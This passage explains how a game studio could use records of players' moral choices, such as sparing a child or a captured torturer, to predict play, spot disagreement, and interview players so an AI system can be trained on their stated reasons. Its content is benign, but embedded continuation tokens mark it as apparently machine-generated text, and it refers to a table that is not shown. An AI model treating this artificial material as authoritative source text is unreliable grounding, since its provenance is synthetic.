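A studio that only wants to predict play can use any of the four explanations in the table, because each predicts 73%. It can also use the records to build computer-controlled teammates that behave like people or to find scenes that confuse newcomers. When the rewards or the story change, the studio needs to recheck its predictions, which it can do with the next batch of players.

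The records can also show where players disagree. If 97% of players spare a child and 52% spare a captured torturer, the second scene is more likely to involve a moral dispute. Some players might kill the torturer only for better loot, though, so researchers would have to rule that out first. They should also keep the results for different groups of players separate, since an average would hide a minority that disagrees strongly.

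Finding disagreements helps researchers decide which questions to ask. Of 100 random players interviewed, about three will not have spared the child, but about 48 will not have spared the torturer. The interviewer can ask players why they chose as they did, what they would want done with a real prisoner, and whether they would want an AI system to follow the same rule. The possible answers should include some the game didn't offer, such as handing the torturer over to a court. Players would then know what their answers were for, and the developer could train on the answers and the reasons behind them instead of on the button presses.
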